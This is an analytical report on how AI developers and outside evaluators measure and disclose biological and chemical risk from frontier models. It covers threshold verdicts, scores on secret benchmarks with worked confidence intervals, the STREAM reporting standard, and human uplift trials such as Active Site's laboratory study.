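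Sometimes the developer has not set a threshold. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out on its own. Turner quotes the company's admission that it did not yet have "an indicative threshold" for a concerning result. The score could inform OpenAI's judgment, but outsiders could not predict how.

Before testing, a developer should describe some results that would change its verdict, even if it doesn't set a single numerical trigger. There is a good argument against such a trigger. Researchers don't know which exam score corresponds to a dangerous ability, and a developer that fixed a number too early might have to act on a meaningless result or ignore a real one.

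### Definitions that change

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among its policy changes since the previous risk report. The change may be an improvement, but a reader comparing the year's "not crossed" verdicts may be looking at models judged against different thresholds.

Anthropic at least announced the change. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a legitimate correction or just convenient for the developer. A developer could remove most of the suspicion by judging the same model under both the old and the new definitions.

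### When every model is over the line

A threshold is most informative when some models are over it and others are not. That stage seems to be ending for the lower thresholds. OpenAI treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology in mid-2026, although they differed in ability. Anthropic treated both Mythos 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July as over CB-1 and under CB-2. It still judged Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, differently, considering its help to would-be attackers "limited", with some uncertainty.

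If a reader is already 95% sure that the next flagship model will be above the capability threshold, even the strong test in the table can raise that to only about 99%. The model may also have become much more dangerous while the verdict stayed the same.

Anthropic has responded with a policy, adopted in February 2026, that puts less emphasis on determining whether a model has a given capability and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of its card for Claude Mythos Preview. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that its protections made catastrophic risk from known weapons "low, but still not negligible". Such a statement describes the risk that remains after safeguards, which is what the public ultimately cares about, but it is even harder to disprove than a claim about a threshold.

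### The threshold exceedance framework

In July 2026 Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, proposed a stricter procedure in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They break a verdict into criteria that the testers define before collecting any data. The criteria specify who counts as a non-expert, what a plan must cover and how large an improvement must be.

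They tested this on a pre-release model with 527 participants, who wrote attack plans that nobody carried out. The 139 assigned to biology had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field. One group used only the internet. Another had the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This design separates a model's ability to help create a plan from its ability to help improve one. Experts graded each plan four to six times without knowing which plans had involved the model.

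| Criterion | Bar | Result in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Material uplift over the internet | A statistically significant gain of at least 10% of a grading scale, for both new and revised plans | Not met |
| Expert-level instruction | At least 10% of model-assisted plans | Met (19%) |
| Practical technical instruction | More than 70% of model-assisted plans | Met (96%) |
| Likelihood of success | Rates derived from historical attacks | Not met |

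The framework counts uplift as established only if a model exceeds every criterion. That happened only in the radiological domain, so the verdict for biology was "not reached".

This is clearly better than an unexplained judgment. Another team could apply the same rule to the same model, and a different answer would show that one of the teams had made a mistake. Readers can also see that the model came closer to the threshold on some criteria than on others. In chemistry, for example, experts rated the instruction as expert-level in 69% of plans, yet the testers found no material uplift. Publishing only the first result would have been much more alarming.

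But the rule is hard to trigger, because every test must flag the model. If each of four tests caught a dangerous model 90% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, all four would catch it only 66% of the time. Real mistakes overlap, so the drop in detection would be smaller, and there would also be fewer false alarms. Still, the framework makes "reached" more convincing and "not reached" less convincing, which is the opposite of what a reader who mainly fears false reassurance needs.

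A large relative change can also fall short of the 10% requirement. The lowest of the experts' average estimates was that a biological plan written with the model had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. On that estimate, the model could not have added ten percentage points even if it had made success ten times as likely. It could have met the requirement on other scales, such as the accuracy of individual steps.

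Thresholds can still change under this framework. Gupta and colleagues chose the 10% and 70% thresholds for instruction after discussions with experts, and they expect the rubrics and thresholds to need recalibration as models improve. Every domain passed both thresholds, so these criteria already no longer distinguish between domains.

A larger limitation is that the study tested novices. It could help settle whether models have really crossed CB-1 or High, where developers have been acting as a precaution since 2025, but it can't determine whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist. CB-2 requires that ability, and Anthropic's judgments about that threshold have become the least certain.

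Publishing results by domain reveals more than a single verdict, because readers learn where this model helped most. Before the model's wider release, the developer trained it against the weaknesses found in the study and updated its content filters. In repeat tests afterward, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

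## Counts and scores from tests whose questions stay secret

A verifier that keeps its test questions private can still publish how many of them the model got right. A statement such as "the model solved 17 of 20 tasks" gives an attacker very little. It is also easier to refute than a verdict, because a second evaluator could rerun the tasks. But readers can't tell what solving a task involved, and with only 20 tasks, luck can affect the score a great deal.

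### What a bare count leaves out

Suppose a test has 100 secret tasks, 80 easy and 20 hard. An older model and a newer one both solve all the easy tasks, but the older model solves 4 of the hard ones and the newer model solves 12. The total rises from 84 to 92, which looks like a modest improvement, although the number of hard tasks solved has tripled.

Something similar seems to be happening with real tests. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks.

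A total also gives a trivial task the same weight as a dangerous one. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a refusal test that avoids this. Its 542 prompts fall into three tiers of risk. The highest covers topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, and the lowest covers ordinary biology that everyone should be able to ask about. SecureBio publishes one score for refusing hazardous prompts and another for answering benign ones, so a model can't do well on both by refusing everything. Grouping results by difficulty or severity also reveals less to attackers than grouping them by field, which can show where a model is strongest.

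Even the number of tasks can be confusing. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, started with 1,010 prompts and ended with 942 answers for 15 experts to grade. The researchers had run three versions of the prompts, merged the answers from two of them, and removed duplicates, refusals and nonsense, so the ratio of the two numbers, 93%, is not the share of prompts the model answered. Readers can see this because the paper lists these steps. It does not name the model, which refused so rarely that the researchers thought naming it could be an information hazard.

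Readers also need the grading rule. If a model gets nine steps right in every ten-step task, it scores 90% when graders award a point for each step and 0% when one mistake fails the whole task. The rule can also affect comparisons between models. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on the VCT, SecureBio's virology exam, the same as the earlier o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single answer. On SecureBio's recommended version, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that the easier format may have concealed a real improvement. OpenAI had also used an early edition of the exam with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

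A count can be accurate and still mislead if the evaluator chose it from several. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% and an evaluator gives it five different sets of 20 tasks. The lowest of the five scores has about an even chance of being 35% or less. If the evaluator published only that score, it would be accurate for that set but would badly understate the model's ability. Evaluators could prevent this by promising before testing to report the score on every set, provided someone could check how many sets there were.

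### How much a small test can show

Even a fair, well-described test includes only some of the tasks the verifier could have set. A confidence interval shows the resulting uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, recommends intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. Roughly, these are the success rates on similar questions that fit the result reasonably well.

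Readers can work out such an interval themselves if the verifier discloses both the number of successes, k, and the number of tasks, n. The Wilson formula, a standard method, gives the two ends of the interval as

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) ÷ (n + 3.84).

For 83 out of 100, this is (84.92 ± 7.61) ÷ 103.84, or 74% to 89%.

| Result | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 83 of 100 | 83% | 74% to 89% |
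| 87 of 100 | 87% | 79% to 92% |
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |

A score of 17 out of 20 is higher than 83 out of 100 but much less certain. It could come from a model that fails one task in three or from one that fails one in twenty. If a verifier publishes only "85%", readers can't see how uncertain the score is.

A result of zero is especially easy to misread. If a model fails all 30 attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be nearly 10%. A model with a 10% success rate would fail all 30 attempts with a probability of 0.9^30, or about 4%. As a shortcut, when every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably plausible. A verifier would need about 300 straight failures to bring that rate down to 1%.

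A 10% success rate could matter a great deal because attackers can try more than once. With ten independent attempts, they would have a 65% chance of at least one success, though they would also need to recognize which attempt had worked. A statement that the model never succeeded in 30 attempts is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds.

### When intervals mislead

The formula works only if the tasks are independent. Suppose a verifier writes 20 tasks and words each in five ways, making 100. The model solves 17 of the original tasks in every wording and the other three in none, scoring 85 out of 100. Applied to all 100, the formula gives an interval of 77% to 91%, but the model was tested on only 20 distinct tasks, so the correct interval is still 64% to 95%.

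Tasks can also overlap in less obvious ways. The 21 unpublished results that OpenAI asked GPT-6.2 Astra to predict came from only seven academics, according to Turner. If one academic's experiments resemble each other, the test contains fewer than 21 independent pieces of evidence. Repeating a test doesn't solve this problem. Ten runs of 20 tasks show how consistent the model is on those tasks, not how it would do on 180 new ones. Similarly, 30 failures at one task are weak evidence of how it would do on others.

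An interval also covers only chance variation on the day of the test. SecureBio reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering BioTIER's benign prompts jumped from about 37% to 57%. An interval calculated correctly in October would have been misleading a few weeks later.

Errors that all push a score in the same direction are worse than random errors, because adding tasks does not reduce them. If the answer key is wrong, or the testers did too little to bring out the model's ability, a larger test gives a narrower confidence interval around the wrong score.

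Intervals can also make readers too cautious. ISED warns that if one model scores 83 and another 87, their overlapping intervals may mean there is no statistical reason to think either is better. This is good advice when readers know only the totals. But suppose the second model scores 91, solving everything the first solved plus eight more tasks. The intervals still overlap, at 74% to 89% and 84% to 95%. Yet if the models were equally able, eight tasks that only one of them solved would all go to the same model less than 1% of the time. A verifier could publish how many tasks each model solved that the other did not, without revealing any questions, and readers would learn much more from those counts than from two separate intervals.

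### Details that are safe to publish

When a dataset is too dangerous to release, ISED recommends that evaluators explain how they created and validated it, describe its general features and perhaps supply synthetic examples. Readers can then judge the test without seeing the dataset, and publishing these details carries little risk.

An attestation could start with the test authors' qualifications. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 expert virologists helped develop the VCT. The attestation could also state whether other experts checked the answers and how many questions they rejected. Disclosing that reviewers rejected 5 of 50 questions, for example, would show readers that someone looked for mistakes, and it would not help an attacker.

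Human scores help readers interpret a model's score. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% on the VCT would seem mediocre if SecureBio had not also published the experts' 21.6%. But readers also need to know who the experts were, how long they had and what tools they could use. If the experts were tired or badly paid, their scores will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

A harmless sample question shows what kind of work the model had to do, such as recalling a fact or planning an experiment. The verifier should also say how typical the sample is, because one easy question could give a false impression of the rest.

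Results on held-out tasks help show whether a score reflects memory. Suppose a verifier randomly splits 200 tasks, publishes half and keeps the other half secret. A later model gets 90% on the published tasks and 70% on the secret ones. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, so the model has probably learned from the published tasks, and 70% is the better estimate of its ability.

ISED thinks verifiers must withhold a large share of the tasks for this to work well, because a developer can use published questions to generate similar training material. Evaluators still disagree about how much is enough. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* notes that a biological test is most valid when it closely matches a specific threat, and that such a test may have to stay entirely private. So readers can often see least of the tests they would most like to scrutinize.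 Sharing tests privately with outside auditors reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), contains the fullest list of what a developer should disclose. The list covers chemical and biological benchmarks, has 28 criteria in six groups, and draws on advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. One criterion concerns elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training.

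| Group | What the developer must disclose | What it may keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to threats (3 criteria) | The ability tested and the threat it relates to; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer | Sensitive parts of the sample |
| Construction and grading (9) | Number of questions; answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it. For human graders: their background, their procedure and how far they agreed. For an AI grader: the model used, its instructions and whether anyone checked its grades | Graders' identities; parts of the AI grader's instructions |
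| Elicitation (3) | Version tested; safeguards in place and attempts to get past them; methods for bringing out full ability | Ways past safeguards; other sensitive methods |
| Model's results (3) | Typical or highest scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions | No specific allowance |
| Comparison (5) | If people took the test: their background and recruitment; their scores; their time, tools and incentives. If not: the reason, and another point of comparison | No specific allowance |
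| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and the evidence for it; results that would have changed it; likely progress in the near future; time to consider the results before release; disagreements | Sensitive details of disagreements |

A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for supplying only the required minimum and nothing otherwise. No single test has to meet all 28 criteria because, for example, some apply only to human graders and others only to AI graders. The details must appear in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

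Some of the criteria are particularly valuable when the questions are secret. Under one, the developer reports which scores would count as evidence and whether it decided this before the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the invented example of a multiple-choice test on which novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill in laboratory troubleshooting, because answering the questions is much easier than helping with real work. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the skill. Without this explanation, readers might assume that high and low scores are equally informative.

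Another criterion concerns what evidence would have changed the overall conclusion. In its example, the developer gives two government institutes a list of five conditions before testing and agrees to raise the model's risk level if at least three are met. Outsiders could tell if the developer later moved the threshold, even without seeing any test questions.

The standard also lets developers redact much of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex it is. In the invented sample, most of the answer is missing, but a note gives the length of the missing parts and places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. A developer can withhold other sensitive details and still get full credit if it confirms that it shared them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides an attestation about them.

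This is a sensible compromise, though its value depends on what the independent party writes. If it wrote "We checked 50 answers and found two mistakes", readers could judge how reliable the score was, and another reviewer who found ten mistakes could correct the institute. Writing only "We received the test questions" would not reassure readers.

### How three model reports compared

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, before the standard existed. These were among the most detailed reports at the time, so the industry as a whole would probably have scored lower. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, and the team sent its judgments to the companies for comment. All three team members had helped write STREAM, and they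 acknowledge that other people might score some items differently.

For any one test, the Claude 4 report at least partly met no more than 11 of 23 criteria, and the Gemini report no more than 5 of 19. The o3 report did slightly better, with 11 of 20 on its best test. The companies had different strengths, so when each criterion is scored by the report that handled it best, 16 of 23 were at least partly met, including 8 that were fully met. Developers could therefore improve their reports considerably just by copying one another.

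The Gemini report left out human expert scores, which readers needed to judge how worrying the model's progress was. It compared the new model's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison is less exact.

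None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. They included no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete results that would have overturned their conclusions. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but did not make clear whether they called for facts or for planning. One redacted example could have settled that. With so few questions, a score near the middle of the range would be uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way.

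Nobody appears to have published a similar STREAM assessment of the 2026 reports, so it is hard to say how much practice has improved. Some signs are encouraging. OpenAI disclosed where the results in its GPT-6.2 prediction test came from and that its laboratory simulation had no threshold. In its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio reviewed its own work against AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments. But a self-review is weaker evidence than a comparison by outsiders, and two candid disclosures do not show that the rest of a system card is equally open.

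### A well-reported test can still be a poor guide to risk

STREAM measures only how well a developer describes its tests. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are highly flawed. A perfect score would mean that outsiders have enough information to find the flaws.

The link between benchmark scores and danger is weak. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a research review that is mostly about how far the measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. This is a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A virology exam may not predict whether a model can coach a beginner through months of laboratory work, when equipment breaks and samples spoil.

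Some tests may not measure biological knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that models can solve some tasks about genetic sequences by using simple statistical features, such as a sequence's length. The same test could therefore challenge one model while another solves it by trivial pattern-matching. A verifier can check for this by removing the shortcut and seeing whether the score drops sharply, and can publish the result without publishing the tasks.

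Better-designed questions help only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis of eight developers' testing, found that models had quickly reached the top of the publicly described benchmarks, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skills. Epoch AI could not be certain what this implied for biological risk, because benchmarks leave out so many real-world complications.

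SecureBio, which makes such benchmarks, accepts most of these criticisms. It adds that scores tend to rise smoothly while usefulness can jump, as happened when coding agents suddenly became good enough for everyday work. A three-point gain on a secret test could therefore reflect almost no change in usefulness or a large one.

Benchmarks can be defended as cheap, repeatable and good at ruling out danger. If a model does badly on an exam despite serious efforts to get the best from it, it probably can't give expert help in a laboratory either. This reasoning works well for weak models but is much less useful for the latest ones, which score far above experts on several of these exams. Their scores can't rule out danger, and for the reasons above they don't establish it either.

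To make the scores more meaningful, SecureBio proposes that researchers run a few large trials in which people use AI models in real laboratories, record where the models' advice failed, and look for benchmark questions that expose the same failures. If scores on those questions predicted how much the participants achieved, evaluators could use them to estimate the risk from each new model without repeating the trial. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a trial large enough to calibrate it costs millions.

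## Comparing people with AI to people with internet search

Researchers can get a large or small number from an uplift trial, depending on who took part, what the comparison group could use and how they expressed the difference. A result such as "novices did twice as well" is therefore harder to interpret than it looks.

### How an uplift trial works

The nonprofit Active Site ran its laboratory trial in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. Its paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gives enough detail to follow each step of the trial.

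Active Site recruited adults with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, advertising at universities, on social media and at community events. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many had some familiarity with the subject despite their lack of laboratory experience. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using AI models before dividing them into groups.

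An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Random assignment makes the groups similar in talent and motivation, apart from chance differences, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI. The statistician used random numbers published by a US government agency at times fixed in advance, so outsiders can check that nobody picked who went into each group.

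Both groups could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read online forums but not post in them. The AI group also had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

Active Site set participants five laboratory tasks that used low-risk materials as harmless stand-ins for weapons work. It told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it. Results on a stand-in may be a poor guide to results on the real task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers measure how similar tasks are, and check that results on one stand-in predict results on others like it before applying those results to a dangerous task.

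Participants know whether they have AI, but the people who grade their work don't need to know. Active Site identified participants only by codes. Two coordinators who had no part in the grading collected the samples, and staff mixed samples from both groups before assessing them.

Active Site had also preregistered its main outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks, by filing a dated record of it before the trial began. Active Site counted everyone assigned to a group, and treated the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Dropping them would have made the comparison unfair if weaker participants had been more likely to give up in one group than in the other.

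Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers also have the AI do the task alone. If the AI alone does as well as people who use it, those people may simply be passing on its answers.

### One result as three numbers

In the study by SecureBio and the company Scale AI, Zhang found that novices with only the internet were right about 5% of the time, and novices with AI models about 17%. Accuracy was therefore 12 percentage points higher with AI, or about 3.4 times as high. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rose from 5:95 to 17:83, which gives an odds ratio of 3.9 from these rounded figures. Zhang's headline figure of 4.16 is also an odds ratio, so it is larger than the 3.4-fold increase in accuracy.

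An odds ratio of about 4 can describe very different situations. The first and last rows of this table are invented.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 17% | 12 points | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.6 | 4.0 |

Readers need both success rates, from which they can work out all three measures themselves. In the first row, if 10,000 people tried, 10 would succeed with internet search and 40 with AI. "Four times as likely to succeed" sounds alarming to readers who don't know that 996 out of 1,000 people with AI still fail, while "an increase of 0.3 points" makes the 30 additional successes sound trivial.

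Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it is easy to understand and works across different kinds of task. If someone in the AI group succeeds and nobody in the internet group does, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. In a small trial, this can also happen by chance. If people with only the internet each have a 10% chance of success, all ten people in a group will fail about 35% of the time, and a single success in the AI group then makes the ratio infinite.

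A ratio can also be falsely reassuring when the comparison group scores fairly well. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that would raise safety concerns. *Section 2* reports that the internet group in a 2026 Anthropic trial averaged 0.27 out of 1. Even perfect scores in the AI group would have produced a ratio of only 3.7.

### The smallest effect a trial could detect

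Suppose a verifier assigns 100 novices to each group. Ten people in the internet group and 18 in the AI group complete the task. (All figures are invented.) The difference is 8 points and the ratio is 1.8. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n₁ and n₂ the group sizes, the 95% interval for the difference is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

This is 8 ± 9.6 points, or −1.6 to 17.6, so the model may have made no difference or may have helped a great deal.

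The verifier could have predicted this problem by calculating the trial's power, which is the chance that it will produce a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size is real. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times the square root in the formula. With 100 people in each group and a 10% success rate on the internet alone, the success rate with AI would have to be about 25%. If AI doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, the trial would fail to detect the difference about half the time.

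Researchers often accept 80% power, but Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95% in safety research. In the example, the smallest effect the verifier could detect with 95% power is a rise from 10% to about 30%. To detect a doubling to 20% with the same power, the verifier would need about 325 people in each group.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that a verifier who wants to claim a model is safe use an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is smaller than a limit set in advance. With a limit of 10 points, this trial would fail because the data are compatible with much larger effects.

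### Trials in the laboratory

In Active Site's trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Only nine people completed all three tasks, so the ratio is weak evidence that the models hindered people. One more success in the AI group would have raised it to 0.99.

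Active Site chose its sample size to give 90% power if the success rates were 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks turned out to be much harder than those rates implied. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The result was still informative because it differed from what people had expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasts in Active Site's paper were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

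The models seemed to help with parts of the work. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was significant. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A verifier who could choose which outcome to report after seeing the results could have announced either that AI helped significantly or that it did not.

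Active Site wrote in its summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the result gave it "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems fair for those models and participants. The top of the interval corresponds to a success rate of about 17% with AI, well below the 40% that Active Site had planned for.

But it is less clear why the AI group failed. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and that a chatbot can't easily put into words. A team from SecureBio and RAND tested this explanation on one of the core tasks by reading the AI group's chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

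Before starting the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and a method that could work. Twelve people completed the task, so the hands-on success rate was 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56. The original count had made it seem that most of the failures happened at the bench.

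The 41% covers only the AI group, so it doesn't measure uplift. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, the models' wrong advice evidently explains part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. Outside researchers could discover all this because the tasks were harmless enough for them to examine in detail.

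*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were given a harmless three-day task. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
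|---|---|---|---|
| Completed every step on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Completed every step within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Laboratory confirmed the final product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

Each of these outcomes is reasonable, but the trial had too few people for any of the ratios to be reliable. An expert also helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small for statistically significant results, and argue that such studies should focus on describing how people use AI. For instance, an earlier version of the chatbot, which could see and speak, kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

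They also found the task too easy to reveal much uplift, since most people could complete it without AI. Active Site had the opposite problem, because hardly anyone in either group could complete the three core tasks. A useful stand-in must be too hard for most people alone but achievable with good help, and researchers may need a large pilot to find one.

### Trials of written answers and plans

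The 57 participants in Zhang's study contributed very unequally. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered many questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically completed one task each. Some participants had experience testing or prompting AI models, so they were novices in biology but not necessarily in using AI.

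The participants with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On SecureBio's virology exam they scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for people with only the internet and 22.2% for experts without AI. The AI group scored lower on one long design task, 53.4% against 58.2%. Zhang suggests this was because everyone had received the key research paper, so there was less for the AI to find. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

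Anthropic tested planning rather than knowledge. In its trial, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), contractors drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded them. The institute listed no comparable trial for any of the six other developers it reviewed. In a table of earlier studies, Gupta and colleagues give Anthropic's uplift ratios as 2.53 and 1.70. Each group had only eight to ten people, so a few unusually good or bad plans could change these ratios considerably.

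In April 2026, Anthropic reported two trials of Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctorates or similar training. In one, the biologists wrote a detailed laboratory protocol, and graders checked it for 18 mistakes that would each make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these mistakes, significantly fewer than the internet group's. Those written with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and those written with the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. But the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete 16 hours of work, while the other groups had three, and the groups were small, so the trial can't establish which of the older models was more helpful.

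In its other trial, Anthropic asked ten biologists to plan a catastrophic scenario with Mythos Preview. The graders judged that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. The system card describes no comparison group, so the uplift was the graders' estimate rather than a measured difference between groups. In a review of the later Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run larger human trials.

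Gupta and colleagues' study for Amazon, which found no material uplift in biology, was much larger. The team invited more than 7,000 people to find 527 suitable participants across four kinds of weapon. It also tried to give each group a similar mix of experience with AI.

Gupta and colleagues compared plans on many scales, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections like this one can hide real risks, and want researchers to publish the uncorrected results as well.

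The trials differ in what they disclose as well as in design.

| Trial | People in each group | Time allowed | Comparison group's tools | Kept private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | 77 with AI, 76 without | 39 four-hour sessions | Internet, with AI answers blocked | Participants' conversations with the models |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 5 and 5 | Two attempts at a three-day task | Online sources without AI | Little; the paper lists each person's results |
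| Zhang | 57 in total, some in both conditions | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Internet, with AI answers switched off | Operational detail; questions from private tests |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 | Up to two days | Basic internet resources | Plans and detailed grading rules |
| Anthropic's protocol trial, 2026 | 12 and 10 with AI, 6 without | 16 hours | Internet only | Protocols and detailed grading rules |
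| Gupta and colleagues, biology | 49 with AI, 45 without, 45 who added AI on the second day | One or two days | Traditional search engine | The model's name; full plans |

### Why laboratory and computer results differ

Zhang found a large effect and Active Site found none on its main outcome, although both used models from about the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

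One reason is that people can pass on a model's written answer without understanding it, but must do laboratory work by hand. In Zhang's study, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so some participants would have done better by copying the model's answers. Demonstrations seem to matter more in the laboratory. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

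Laboratory work also requires every step to succeed. If AI raises the chance of success at each of three steps from 40% to 50%, the chance of completing all three nearly doubles, from 6.4% to 12.5%. A trial with 75 people in each group would usually miss this difference because so few people would complete all three steps. A study that scores hundreds of separate answers has much more data.

People may also fail to use a model effectively. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model find the problem. But participants who used the models more did no better, so heavier use may not have been enough.

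Poor hands-on skill is therefore only part of the explanation, and a verifier shouldn't treat it as a permanent barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience in the laboratory. The reanalysis of Active Site's trial partly supports this view, since many people went wrong before their manual skill could matter.

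Computer-based trials don't all find uplift either, and how a trial scores success can matter as much as whether it takes place in a laboratory. Amazon's participants also worked in writing, but experts judged whole plans, and the trial counted uplift only if both new and revised plans showed a sizable improvement.

### How soon a result expires

Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, according to an essay by one of the trial's senior authors, published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. The trial's paper came out in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and by then its results did not cover the newest models.

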